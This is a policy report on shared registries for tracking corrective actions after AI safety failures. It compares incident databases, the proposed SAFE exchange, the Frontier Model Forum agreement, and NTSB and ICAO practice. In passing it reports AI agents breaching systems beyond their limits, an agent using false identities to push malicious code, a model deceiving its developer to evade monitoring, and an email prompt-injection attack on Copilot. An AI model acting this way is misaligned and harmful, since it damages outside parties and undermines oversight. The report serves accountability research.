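# Tracking Safety Fixes Across AI Developers with Shared Corrective-Action Registries

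## What a corrective-action registry records

A corrective-action registry is a shared record of what several organisations have each undertaken to change after a failure and how far each change has progressed. The idea comes from quality management. Certified or accredited organisations have to find the cause of a failure, remove it and check whether the removal worked, and American rules place a similar duty on medical device makers. A device maker's records normally stay inside the firm unless an inspector asks for them. A registry would let other firms and outsiders read such records side by side. AI has several databases of failures, but much less documentation of what anyone did afterwards.

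The gap became pressing in 2026, when several frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) disclosed that their agents had acted outside their limits. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a model that Anthropic was testing filed visa applications on a live government website. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security-company executive estimated that four developers made roughly 30 such disclosures between July and October, and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The White House's task force on advanced AI then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Outsiders can usually see whether a company has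 disclosed an incident, but it is much harder for them to see whether the remedy followed, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that somebody check.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

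Official definitions differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential dangers. The survey by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, finds the same emphasis on actual harm in the EU AI Act, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, covers some cases before any harm occurs, such as a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) added the "control incident". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definition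 as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the controls its operator imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. Such an event counts even if it affected nobody outside the developer.

How a registry defines an incident determines which failures it records. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise and found unauthorised activity in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes one agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. This was an incident under a definition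 based on limits, but at most a near miss under one based on harm. A registry that admitted only harmful events would therefore have no entry for it and no fix to track.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish a flaw, which is a condition of the system, from an incident, which happens once the system meets the outside world. This distinction matters more for a registry than for an incident database, because a fix addresses the flaw. Since one flaw may produce many incidents and one incident may result from several flaws, fixes cannot be recorded as an extra column in a list of incidents.

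### Correction and corrective action

A corrective action is a specific change meant to stop a known failure from happening again. Quality managers distinguish it from a correction, which deals only with the instance at hand. *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, a guide from the American standards body ANSI, gives reworking a faulty product as an example of a correction. Changing the process that produced the fault would be a corrective action. Corrections can stop the damage while someone looks for the cause. A preventive action removes the cause of a potential problem, according to the ISO vocabulary reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Preventive action*.

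Public reports of AI failures often describe actions that look like corrections. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, ran a keyword analysis of the reports on 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of them. Taking a system offline stops the harm for as long as it stays offline, but the keywords don't show what, if anything, the developer changed before switching it back on.

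Fix status is the stage a corrective action has reached: planned, in progress, reported complete or verified. The status is self-reported when the organisation responsible for the fix enters it and nobody outside the organisation checks it.

### How a registry differs from an incident database

A corrective-action registry would record what the responsible organisation did after an incident, and its maintainers would have to keep updating it after news coverage stops. An incident database records the incident itself. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, describes its purpose in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) as a collective memory of failures, meant to stop companies from repeating one another's mistakes.

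The AI Incident Database also records responses to incidents. Its *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* describes a response as a public official response from an entity allegedly responsible for the system. A press statement meets that description whether or not the company changed anything. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found very few official responses in the database.

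Researchers studying remedies have had to rely on journalism. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found an explicit mitigation in 6,893 of them. The results show what kinds of response companies and governments choose, including system restrictions, lawsuits, and "avoidance and denial". But an article records a claim only as of one date, so if a company announces a new filter and drops it months later, the article still counts as reporting a mitigation.

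Official forms can also leave it unclear whether anyone fixed the system. The European Commission's draft template for serious incidents has a field for the incident's end date, which Sidhu and colleagues point out could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own proposed template avoids this ambiguity with a field for when the system returned to normal functioning. But it has no field for a corrective action or its status, so a reporter could fill it in the same way whether someone had repaired the system or only restarted it.

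### The life of one record

Suppose a coding agent has instructions to work only in a test copy of a customer's database but deletes rows from the live one.

A record opens when the customer or the developer files a report. The report describes what the agent did, names the model and version, and dates the event. The template from Sidhu and colleagues lets reporters mark a date as known, estimated or unknown, and gives each case an identifier so that later reports can be linked to the first. Both features suit a registry because early reports are often wrong in detail.

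**Analysis.** The developer looks for causes. One common technique, the "five whys", is to ask why until the answer is something the organisation can change. The agent deleted live rows because it held a password to the live database. It held the password because the test environment had copied the live settings, and the copy went through because nobody had to approve new environments. Requiring that approval would also protect the developer's next customer, which changing the one password would not.

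**Action assigned.** For each cause, the developer enters a change, a person responsible, a due date and, ideally, criteria for success. Sometimes the developer will decide to do nothing. *Corrective and Preventive Action Basics* (Tartal, 2014), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) training course, lists "no further action necessary" as a possible outcome of an investigation. The registry needs to record that decision too, so that readers can tell it apart from a case the developer forgot.

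An action is **reported complete** when the developer says it is done, for example after engineers remove live passwords from all test environments. At this stage, the developer's report is the registry's only evidence of the fix.

**Check.** The FDA's rules require a device maker to verify or validate that its action is effective and does not adversely affect the finished device. Both requirements are relevant to AI fixes too. According to the National Law Review's summary, the October practices from the three US agencies recommend replaying the steps that led to an incident to see whether the strengthened controls would now catch it. They also recommend that recovery from an incident during training neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. A replay tests only the route the agent took last time, and an agent without the password may find another way in.

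Who checked a fix is separate from how well it was checked. Under the device rules, the manufacturer verifies its own fixes, and FDA investigators may read the file. A firm can therefore test a fix thoroughly and still have only a self-reported status.

Verified closure means closing the record only after someone other than the responsible organisation has checked the fix. A registry that also allows closure based only on the developer's report should label the two kinds of closure differently, since readers will otherwise count them together.

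**Reopening.** If the agent deletes live data again in the spring, that is a recurrence, and the old record should reopen. This requires a rule for deciding when two failures are the same one, and AI has no agreed rule. Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeat occurrences count as one incident or many as an open problem. If every repeat opens a new record, the old one stays closed, and a developer that has claimed to fix the same flaw three times can point to three closures. Developers also replace their models often, so the record has to name the version that received the fix.

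### Three questions behind a "closed" count

The share of records marked closed, the obvious summary of a registry, combines three questions: whether anyone reported the failure, whether the developer made the fix, and whether the fix worked.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose AI systems at a group of developers fail 200 times in a year. The developers detect half of the failures and report 40% of those they detect, which puts 40 records in the registry. They mark 36 of the 40 closed, and 70% of those fixes hold.

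| Stage (invented figures) | Failures | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 200 | 100% |
| Detected | 100 | 50% |
| Reported to the registry | 40 | 20% |
| Marked closed | 36 | 18% |
| Closed with a fix that holds | about 25 | about 13% |

A reader of the registry sees that 36 of 40 records, or 90%, are closed. Completeness, the share of all relevant failures that appear in the registry, is 20%. The share of all failures with a lasting fix is about 13%, the product of the four rates (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.126). The roughly 11 closed records that did not hold include changes the developer never properly made and changes it made that did not work, and only a check can distinguish them.

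The 13% figure is based on the assumption that nobody fixed any of the 160 failures outside the registry, which is probably too pessimistic. The developers knew about 60 of them. If they fixed half of those without reporting it, and the fixes held equally well, another 21 failures would have a lasting remedy and the total would rise to about 23%. Readers can't tell from the registry whether this happened.

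Improving the closure rate would also help the least. Closing the last four records would add fewer than three lasting fixes, while doubling the number of reports, with the other rates unchanged, would add 25. The rate can improve without anything getting safer. If the developers had never reported the four failures they could not close, the registry would show 36 out of 36 failures closed.

The true rates for AI, including the detection rate, are mostly unknown. Mumtaz and colleagues found that internal monitoring caught only 24 of their 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases brought the rest to light. The 5% figure surely understates how much companies detect, because a public database misses most of what they catch and settle in private. Another study, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3%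 of production failures in cloud services for generative AI. Both figures cover only failures that somebody eventually noticed. Estimating the share that went unnoticed, which the example simply sets at half, requires some other kind of evidence.

### Who would use a registry

A registry is most directly useful to other developers. A developer that reads about the copied passwords can inspect its own test environments as a preventive action. It can also see which remedies failed elsewhere before it copies them. To do this, it needs technical detail about the cause and the change, because a status alone would help little.

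Regulators would look for overdue actions and recurring flaws. They have the strongest reason to care about completeness, since a firm with few records may be safe or may just not be reporting its problems. Customers want to know whether the version they run has the fix. Insurers would be most interested in how often fixes hold. Hoefer expects incident records to give them a better sense of which controls reduce risk, and Wei and Heim likewise list insurance estimates and the evaluation of safety measures among the uses of incident data. Affected parties are in the weakest position. Many of those in the 2026 cases had never chosen to deal with the agent that reached them, and they have no contract that entitles them to an account of the repair. They would therefore benefit more from a verified status than anyone with access to the developer's engineers.

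These readers differ in what they want from an entry. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a penalty discourages the candour that learning depends on. An entry that explains the cause of a problem and gives the date the developer first knew of it would help a rival's engineers, but it would also be the most useful kind of entry for a claimant's lawyer.

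## How AI incident databases and exchanges handle fixes

Most public databases of AI failures draw on news articles and other published material, so their editors learn of a fix only if someone announces it. Exchanges among companies could do better, because companies know more about their own fixes than journalists do. One exchange has linked six large developers since March 2025, and a wider coalition proposed another in August 2026. Both designs rely on confidentiality, which helps companies discuss their failures but makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether those failures were fixed.

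### What the databases record

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compare the main fields of four databases with those of a fifth that they built. The comparison covers only each database's documented coding scheme, so an individual entry may still mention a repair in its text.

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and a community of editors groups the reports about one event into one incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that it ranks submitters on a leaderboard to widen its coverage. Editors can admit an alleged harm before anyone has proved it. The database also hosts several classification schemes, including one that sorts incidents by harm and another that sorts them by technical cause and marks each cause as known or only potential. The second would help a registry, since a corrective action has to address a cause, but no scheme covers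 every incident in the database. The closest thing the database has to a record of fixes is the official response described earlier.

The OECD runs an incident monitor and has published a common reporting framework. The monitor finds incidents and hazards by following reputable news outlets. It treats a cluster of articles as one event and labels it by harm, severity, affected groups and location. The monitor would pick up a fix made months later only if a news outlet reported it.

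The framework is a reporting template that the OECD intends as a benchmark across countries and sectors. It uses the OECD's harm-based definition of an incident. A proposal by Dixon and Frase, which Sidhu and colleagues summarise, builds on that definition and lists what a mandatory report should contain: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people or organisations affected, and the context. A company could supply all of this within days of the incident, before fixing anything.

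AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public, and its editors curate the entries by hand. Its definition requires that an event "becomes public", so a failure that a developer finds and fixes without disclosing it cannot qualify, even if other developers could learn from the fix.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, domain and severity of harm. It has the same gaps as the database because relabeling existing entries doesn't add failures that were never submitted.

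| Source | Who supplies and edits records | What counts as one record | Field for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submits, editors group reports | Alleged harm or near-harm event | Official response, if published |
| OECD monitor | OECD, from news outlets | Incident or hazard, as a cluster of articles | None listed |
| OECD framework | Whoever adopts the template | Event or series of events causing harm | None listed |
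| AIAAIC | Public submits, editors curate | Incident or controversy that became public | None listed |
| MIT tracker | MIT, from the AI Incident Database | Same as the AI Incident Database | None listed |
| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers at a software company | Event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Remediation, from public sources |

"None listed" means that neither Kumar and colleagues nor Sidhu and colleagues mention such a field. They also mention no field in any of the six for a fix's status, its completion date or proof that it worked.

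### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to tracking fixes, because its records have a place for remediation. Researchers at the software company Anaconda compiled it, and developers do not enter anything in it. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of failures disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. One curator set the labels and a second person reviewed all of them.

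Each record needs a source that the researchers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the quotation proves the source made a claim, but not every detail of the claim. At best, then, a remediation entry relays a vendor's own claim to have fixed the flaw and shows where the vendor made it. The paper gives coding rules for harm, autonomy, cause and guardrails but none for remediation, and it does not count how many of the 487 failures anyone fixed.

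Public sources might not support such a count anyway. For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources had no information on how the system's safety controls had performed, and the researchers left that field out of their statistics. Vendor advisories probably mention patches more often than guardrail performance, so information about fixes may be missing less often. But companies that won't disclose how a control performed may also disclose little about its replacement.

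An incident registry can mention a repair without anybody tracking it. In one record, a research demonstration showed that 11,908 exposed credentials worked, and the affected vendors then replaced or revoked them. The registry cites this response as evidence that the exposure had real consequences for someone. However, revoking a leaked key is only a correction, because a corrective action would address the cause of the leak.

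Some of the design would suit a corrective-action registry. Every record has a permanent identifier that the curators never reassign, and a field stays marked as unknown when the source does not give a clear answer. Without the "unknown" label, readers could take a blank under "fix" to mean that the developer had done nothing.

The rule for separating records would cause more trouble. If attackers exploit a vulnerability after someone discloses it, the registry can give the attack its own record, provided it has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm. This makes sense for counting incidents, but someone tracking fixes could find the vendor's patch announcement in one record and the evidence that the patch failed in another. An optional link to a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known software vulnerability, could connect the two records, but only if someone had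 assigned a number.

The company behind the registry sells products for securing agents, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest. A process for correcting records independently of the company was planned but not yet running in September 2026. This would matter more in a registry of fixes, because a developer with a record marked "not fixed" would want a neutral party to review its objection.

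### Why companies do not fill the gap

McGregor expected companies and governments to contribute their own records to a network of databases, but after eight years they largely have not. McGregor attributes this to legal risk, because a lawsuit over a product requires a harm, and a company that documents the harms its AI has caused may have to hand those documents to the other side. Companies do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

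McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. These requirements are often corrective actions. Companies that follow this advice may fix more of their failures, but the records of those fixes will stay inside the company.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Another way to learn about fixes is to start with someone outside the company who has found a flaw. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

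Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the developer and explains how to reproduce it. The developer confirms the flaw and works on a fix while the two agree on a publication date. On that date, one or both publish a record of the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The delay gives users time to get the fix before attackers can read about the flaw. The date also puts pressure on the developer, because the finder may publish even if the fix is late.

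Software companies have worked this way for decades, but AI complicates several of the steps. A software bug usually appears every time someone follows the same steps, whereas a model may fail on one attempt and behave well on the next. So the person who finds a flaw has to report how often it occurs, and the developer has to report how much the fix reduces that rate. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 30 attempts in 100 to 2, developers might disagree about whether the flaw is fixed or only reduced. Finders and developers can also disagree about whether a flaw exists, particularly when the complaint concerns biased or harmful answers rather than a security breach.

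News-based databases gain two things from this process. The first is records of failures that have not hurt anyone yet. In the Agent Incident Registry, 199 of the 487 records came from responsible disclosure, meaning that somebody reported a product flaw without exploiting it. Only 2 of those 199 records involved actual harm, compared with 87 of the 92 records of accidents, in which no attacker was present. Journalists have much less reason to write about a flaw that could delete a database than about an actual deletion.

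The second gain is that the finder can test the fix by rerunning the original attack once the developer announces a repair. If the registry accepts the result, the record can reach verified closure without anyone getting access to the developer's internal systems. The test would be as narrow as any other replay, but a news database has nobody to run one.

Coverage would depend heavily on who looks for incidents. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, one research website was the first source for 75, or 22%. The ten largest sources accounted for 170, just over half. Security researchers mainly look for attacks. An accidental file deletion is more likely to come to light through the customer who lost the files, and that customer may not know how to reproduce the failure.

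**The same flaw can affect several developers.** Developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards may work on another model. Many products also share weaknesses because they run on the same underlying model or connect to the same outside tools. The email attack on Copilot relied on the assistant reading a stranger's text alongside its user's instructions, which most AI assistants that handle email also have to do.

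When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other companies, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

A registry would then need one entry for the flaw and a separate fix status for each developer. If five developers have the same flaw and three report fixing it, labeling it "fixed" would mislead customers of the other two, while labeling it "not fixed" would be unfair to the three. Timing is also harder, because publishing the flaw when the first developer has a fix ready would expose users of the slower developers' systems.

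### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the chip company Nvidia announced a coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance. On 4 August the alliance's members published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first version, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

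SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring control failures, and publish advice on preventing them. An Nvidia executive said it was modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Logs from the software that runs an agent would serve as the flight recorder.

Members would have to report an incident in which an AI system does any of the following, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

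- gains access to another organisation's system, or exploits it, without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation

Certain near misses would count too. Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, the agent's logs, and the permissions and credentials it held.

The draft addresses an excuse that several of the 2026 cases invited, that the agent mistook a real system for part of a test. Such a belief "may explain an incident, but it does not remove the duty to report it". The visa applications that Anthropic's test model filed would fall under the first category, whatever the model believed about the website. The list covers only security, so a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice would not appear on it.

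The deadlines run as follows:

| Step | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send a confidential report to SAFE | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, where appropriate |
| Provide an update on remediation | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive reported that security, legal or investigative constraints can hold back the 30-day public report. A member facing a lawsuit could presumably use the legal exception.

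The 90-day update is the part of SAFE closest to a corrective-action registry. Most of the databases above don't require anyone to follow up on a fix, but SAFE would set a date for doing so for every reportable incident. Neither the Linux Foundation's announcement nor the accounts in Axios and Cybersecurity Dive specify who would check the update or whether the public would see it. If no one checks it, the status of the fix would be self-reported.

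The schedule also lists no later deadline. A member whose fix was unfinished on day 90 could report it as in progress and would not have to report again. Nor would a member have to report a fix that failed on day 120, unless the failure caused a new reportable incident. A second update after, say, a year would catch some of these cases with little extra work.

Parts of the SAFE proposal could support a real check on fixes. The Linux Foundation's announcement says that SAFE might publish reusable tests and detection rules based on the incidents it receives. Customers of the member that reported an incident could then run the resulting test, as could a rival with the same flaw. The announcement also calls for independent governance and says that organisations earn trust through verifiable improvements. It does not say who would verify them, and it describes SAFE as a means of learning rather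 than of blame or enforcement.

SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect an organisation that reports its own failure. A member would preserve detailed evidence of what went wrong and send an account of it to an outside body within four business days, which is close to the written record that McGregor says companies fear. The alliance expects the habit of sharing threat information in cybersecurity to carry over. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but that was a week after the draft came out, and Nvidia had helped to write it. Threat sharing is also an imperfect guide, because a company that warns others about an attacker is mostly describing somebody else's misconduct.

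The Open Secure AI Alliance does not appear to have announced that it has adopted SAFE. In early September its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed the proposal as a current request for comments. In October the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies that wanted to join, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). The alliance already had more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.

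OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not among SAFE's participants. This is a serious gap because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, and SAFE would learn most from the developers outside it. When a questioner suggested that members might not share much with their rivals, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy pointed to the number of participants. But even a large group of members could still file very few reports.

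### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Those four absent companies already share information elsewhere. Together with Amazon and Microsoft, they make up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports. In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three categories that the exchange covers:

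- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to steal a model or tamper with it
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including detecting threats, planning for incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards and training a model to close a known safety gap. These limits make it safer for a firm to tell its competitors about a weakness, because they may not use the information to improve their products in other ways.

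The permitted uses of shared information include finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. A firm that learns of a jailbreak of a rival's model can test its own model and repair it as a preventive action. The public databases seldom hold enough technical detail for this. The brief describes no step in which the recipient, or the firm that first reported the flaw, tells the others whether it made a repair.

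After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum called the results promising and said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Its May brief gives no figures and names no fix. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. It also gives no count of flaws shared or repaired. The May brief promised further updates over the coming months, but by September the only later item about sharing on the Forum's *Publications* page was its director's June testimony to Congress.

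In the one concrete use reported by the press, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The copying was done by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director argues that this is a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the companies also have a strong commercial interest in stopping the copying, and stopping it does not repair a failure in their own models. The case shows that the channel works when members want the same thing, but it is weak evidence that they use it to fix their own mistakes.

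### Sharing in private or reporting to outsiders

The Forum argues that private sharing and mandatory reporting should stay separate because they serve different purposes. Sharing is continuous, goes in every direction and depends on trust, while reporting usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition. The Forum reasons that companies would tell competitors less about a flaw if doing so could trigger a duty to tell a regulator.

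The Forum applies the same reasoning to near misses. Many are too minor for a formal report but still useful as warnings, so it would leave them to voluntary channels. It also warns that a very broad reporting duty would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases, and that short deadlines can force companies to name a cause before they have found it. SAFE's staged deadlines are sensible here because companies report the facts first and the remedy later. Meserole would still rather strengthen existing channels than build new institutions, and asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust law.

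The argument for candour is plausible, and it fits McGregor's experience of companies that will not put their failures in writing. But the Forum's brief treats remediation as part of a third activity, incident response, which it assigns to a company's internal teams and the affected parties. Sharing spreads lessons and reporting informs the authorities, but neither is meant to tell anyone else whether the problem was fixed.

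The objection to the Forum's closed exchange is that outsiders cannot check it. They cannot tell how many repairs "concrete improvements" refers to, or whether a flaw that all six members know about is still unfixed at some of them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, as saying in September 2026 that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine". Chen was not speaking about the Forum.

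OpenAI published its own disclosure policy that month, along with six previously unreported incidents. Under the policy, staff report misaligned behaviour to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI says it will inform the public even before it has finished investigating or taken steps to mitigate the behaviour. Earlier disclosure would be an improvement, as one of the six incidents dated from October 2025. But an earlier disclosure can include less detail about the fix, so outsiders would need a second report to learn how the case ended.

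Most of the Forum's argument concerns the details of a flaw, but outsiders can follow a repair without them. The Forum could publish how many flaws its members shared in a year, how many each affected firm had reported fixed, and how many someone else had retested. Because the Forum has only six members, even these totals might let readers guess which firm was behind on repairs. An auditor bound by the same confidentiality terms could check the repairs without that risk, although the public would have to trust the auditor.

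## How other industries track a fix until it is closed

Transport, aviation oversight, clothing factories and software each have a system for tracking a fix after someone finds a failure. In the first three, people outside the organisation responsible for the fix decide when it is finished. Software vendors mostly announce their own fixes, although customers who run the software themselves can often test them. All four systems were developed for things that stay fixed more reliably than an AI model does, so some of their rules apply to AI much better than others.

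### Transport accidents in the United States

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes to whoever is best placed to make them, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or an airline. It cannot order anyone to comply. It has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It tracks each recommendation until it is closed, which usually takes several years.

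The Board's members assign the status. A recipient writes in to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the staff evaluate the response. Until the members approve that evaluation, the recommendation stays at "Open, Response Received". The main statuses, as the NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines them, are these:

| Status | When the Board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
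| Open, Acceptable Response | The planned action would comply once completed |
| Open, Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, Acceptable Action | The recipient has completed the action |
| Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the objective in another way |
| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees and more letters would not help, or it missed the time goals |
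| Closed, Reconsidered | The recipient convinced the Board that the recommendation was mistaken or unnecessary |
| Closed, No Longer Applicable | Events overtook it, for example because the company went out of business |
| Closed, Superseded | A newer recommendation covers the same ground |

The Board also has a status for action that exceeds what it asked for, and another for recipients that never replied. "Closed" on its own therefore means only that the Board has stopped pursuing the matter. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced eight closures, but counting closures would have overstated the number of fixes by two. Six followed satisfactory action, one was unacceptable, and the Board closed the eighth, a railway recommendation from 2004, because a newer one, which was still open, had superseded it.

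In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, so 88% of those 76 were acceptable. That percentage excludes recommendations closed in other ways and those still open. The 67 also can't be compared with the 131 recommendations issued that year, because the NTSB counts a recommendation once when it issues it and once per recipient when it closes it.

The Board's response to a seaplane crash shows what it accepts as proof that a fix has been made. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controls the plane's pitch, which let a nut unscrew in flight. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, later changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring every time they repair or dismantle the mechanism. It also wrote clearer assembly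 instructions and warned all operators about unapproved seals that made the mechanism harder to put together. The Board closed its three recommendations in April 2026, which was fair because the manufacturer had done what it asked. But the closures establish only that the manual changed and the warning went out, not how many mechanics follow the manual or how many planes still have the seals.

The status list has no label for reopening a recommendation. When an old problem turns up in a new accident, the Board can reclassify or replace a recommendation that is still open. It did both in its report on the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, New York. The NTSB's *Previously Issued Recommendations Reclassified in This Report* lists recommendations from 2005 and 2007 that the Board moved to "Open, Unacceptable Response". The Board closed others, from 2003 and 2007, as unacceptable and issued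 new ones in their place. The report lists each new recommendation next to the number of the one it replaces, so a reader can follow the problem across records.

The Board has several labels for slow or missing replies, but its published definitions set no deadline after which silence counts as unacceptable. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) uses similar statuses, but it changes a recommendation's status to "Open, Unacceptable Response/No Response Received" if it has received no response 270 days after issuing it. The CSB also expects a written timetable before it calls a plan acceptable. Both rules would be easy to copy in an AI registry, which could use a much shorter limit.

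### Aviation oversight by national governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well its 193 member states oversee aviation safety. It tracks fixes to a state's laws, staffing and inspections. Auditors work through a standard list of questions (790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024) and mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory.

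Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding, and the state has to file a corrective action plan for it in ICAO's online system. A training module, ICAO's *How to Conduct PQ Self-Assessment and Submit/Update Corrective Action Plans (CAPs)* (2024), includes a worked example. The question is whether a country's airworthiness inspectors step in when monitoring shows that an aircraft has become less reliable. The plan has four steps:

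| Step | Progress |
|---|---|
| Attend the airlines' reliability meetings | Completed |
| Collect and analyse existing reliability reports | Completed |
| Set up a process for special evaluations or operating restrictions | 25% |
| Define the possible restrictions | Not started |

Each step in the state's plan has a responsible office and a target date. ICAO then grades the plan as addressing the finding fully, partly or not at all. On ICAO's online dashboard, the state has 45 days after the final audit report to request a review, and ICAO has 60 days to finish it.

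None of this progress changes the score. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, a finding closes only when the state has resolved every deficiency in it and ICAO has verified the evidence. Suppose a state has satisfactory answers to 490 of 700 applicable questions, a score of 70%. If it reports 70 more plans complete, the score stays at 70%. If ICAO then validates 50 of them, the score rises to 540 out of 700, or about 77%. The plan in the example above would earn no credit until all four steps were complete and ICAO had accepted the evidence.

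ICAO validates some fixes from its headquarters, mainly documents such as laws and procedures, and sends a team to validate others. The visiting experts can only propose a new mark, and headquarters staff make the decision. The separation is justified because, as Jackson (2021) noted in *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, ICAO's regional offices advise states on their fixes and also have targets for raising those states' scores. In two of the three validation missions that Jackson sampled, one of the regional staff on the team came from the same region as the state.

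**Verification has not kept up with reporting.** In June 2021 the system held 36,407 open plans. States had marked 11,097 of them (30%) complete, but ICAO had not yet validated them. ICAO had never assessed 6,250 of the open plans, even as proposals. States had changed another 15,110 after ICAO assessed them, so those assessments may no longer have applied. Regional staff told Jackson that some states were frustrated because their scores had not changed after they finished the work. Jackson saw a risk that these states would lose the motivation to do more.

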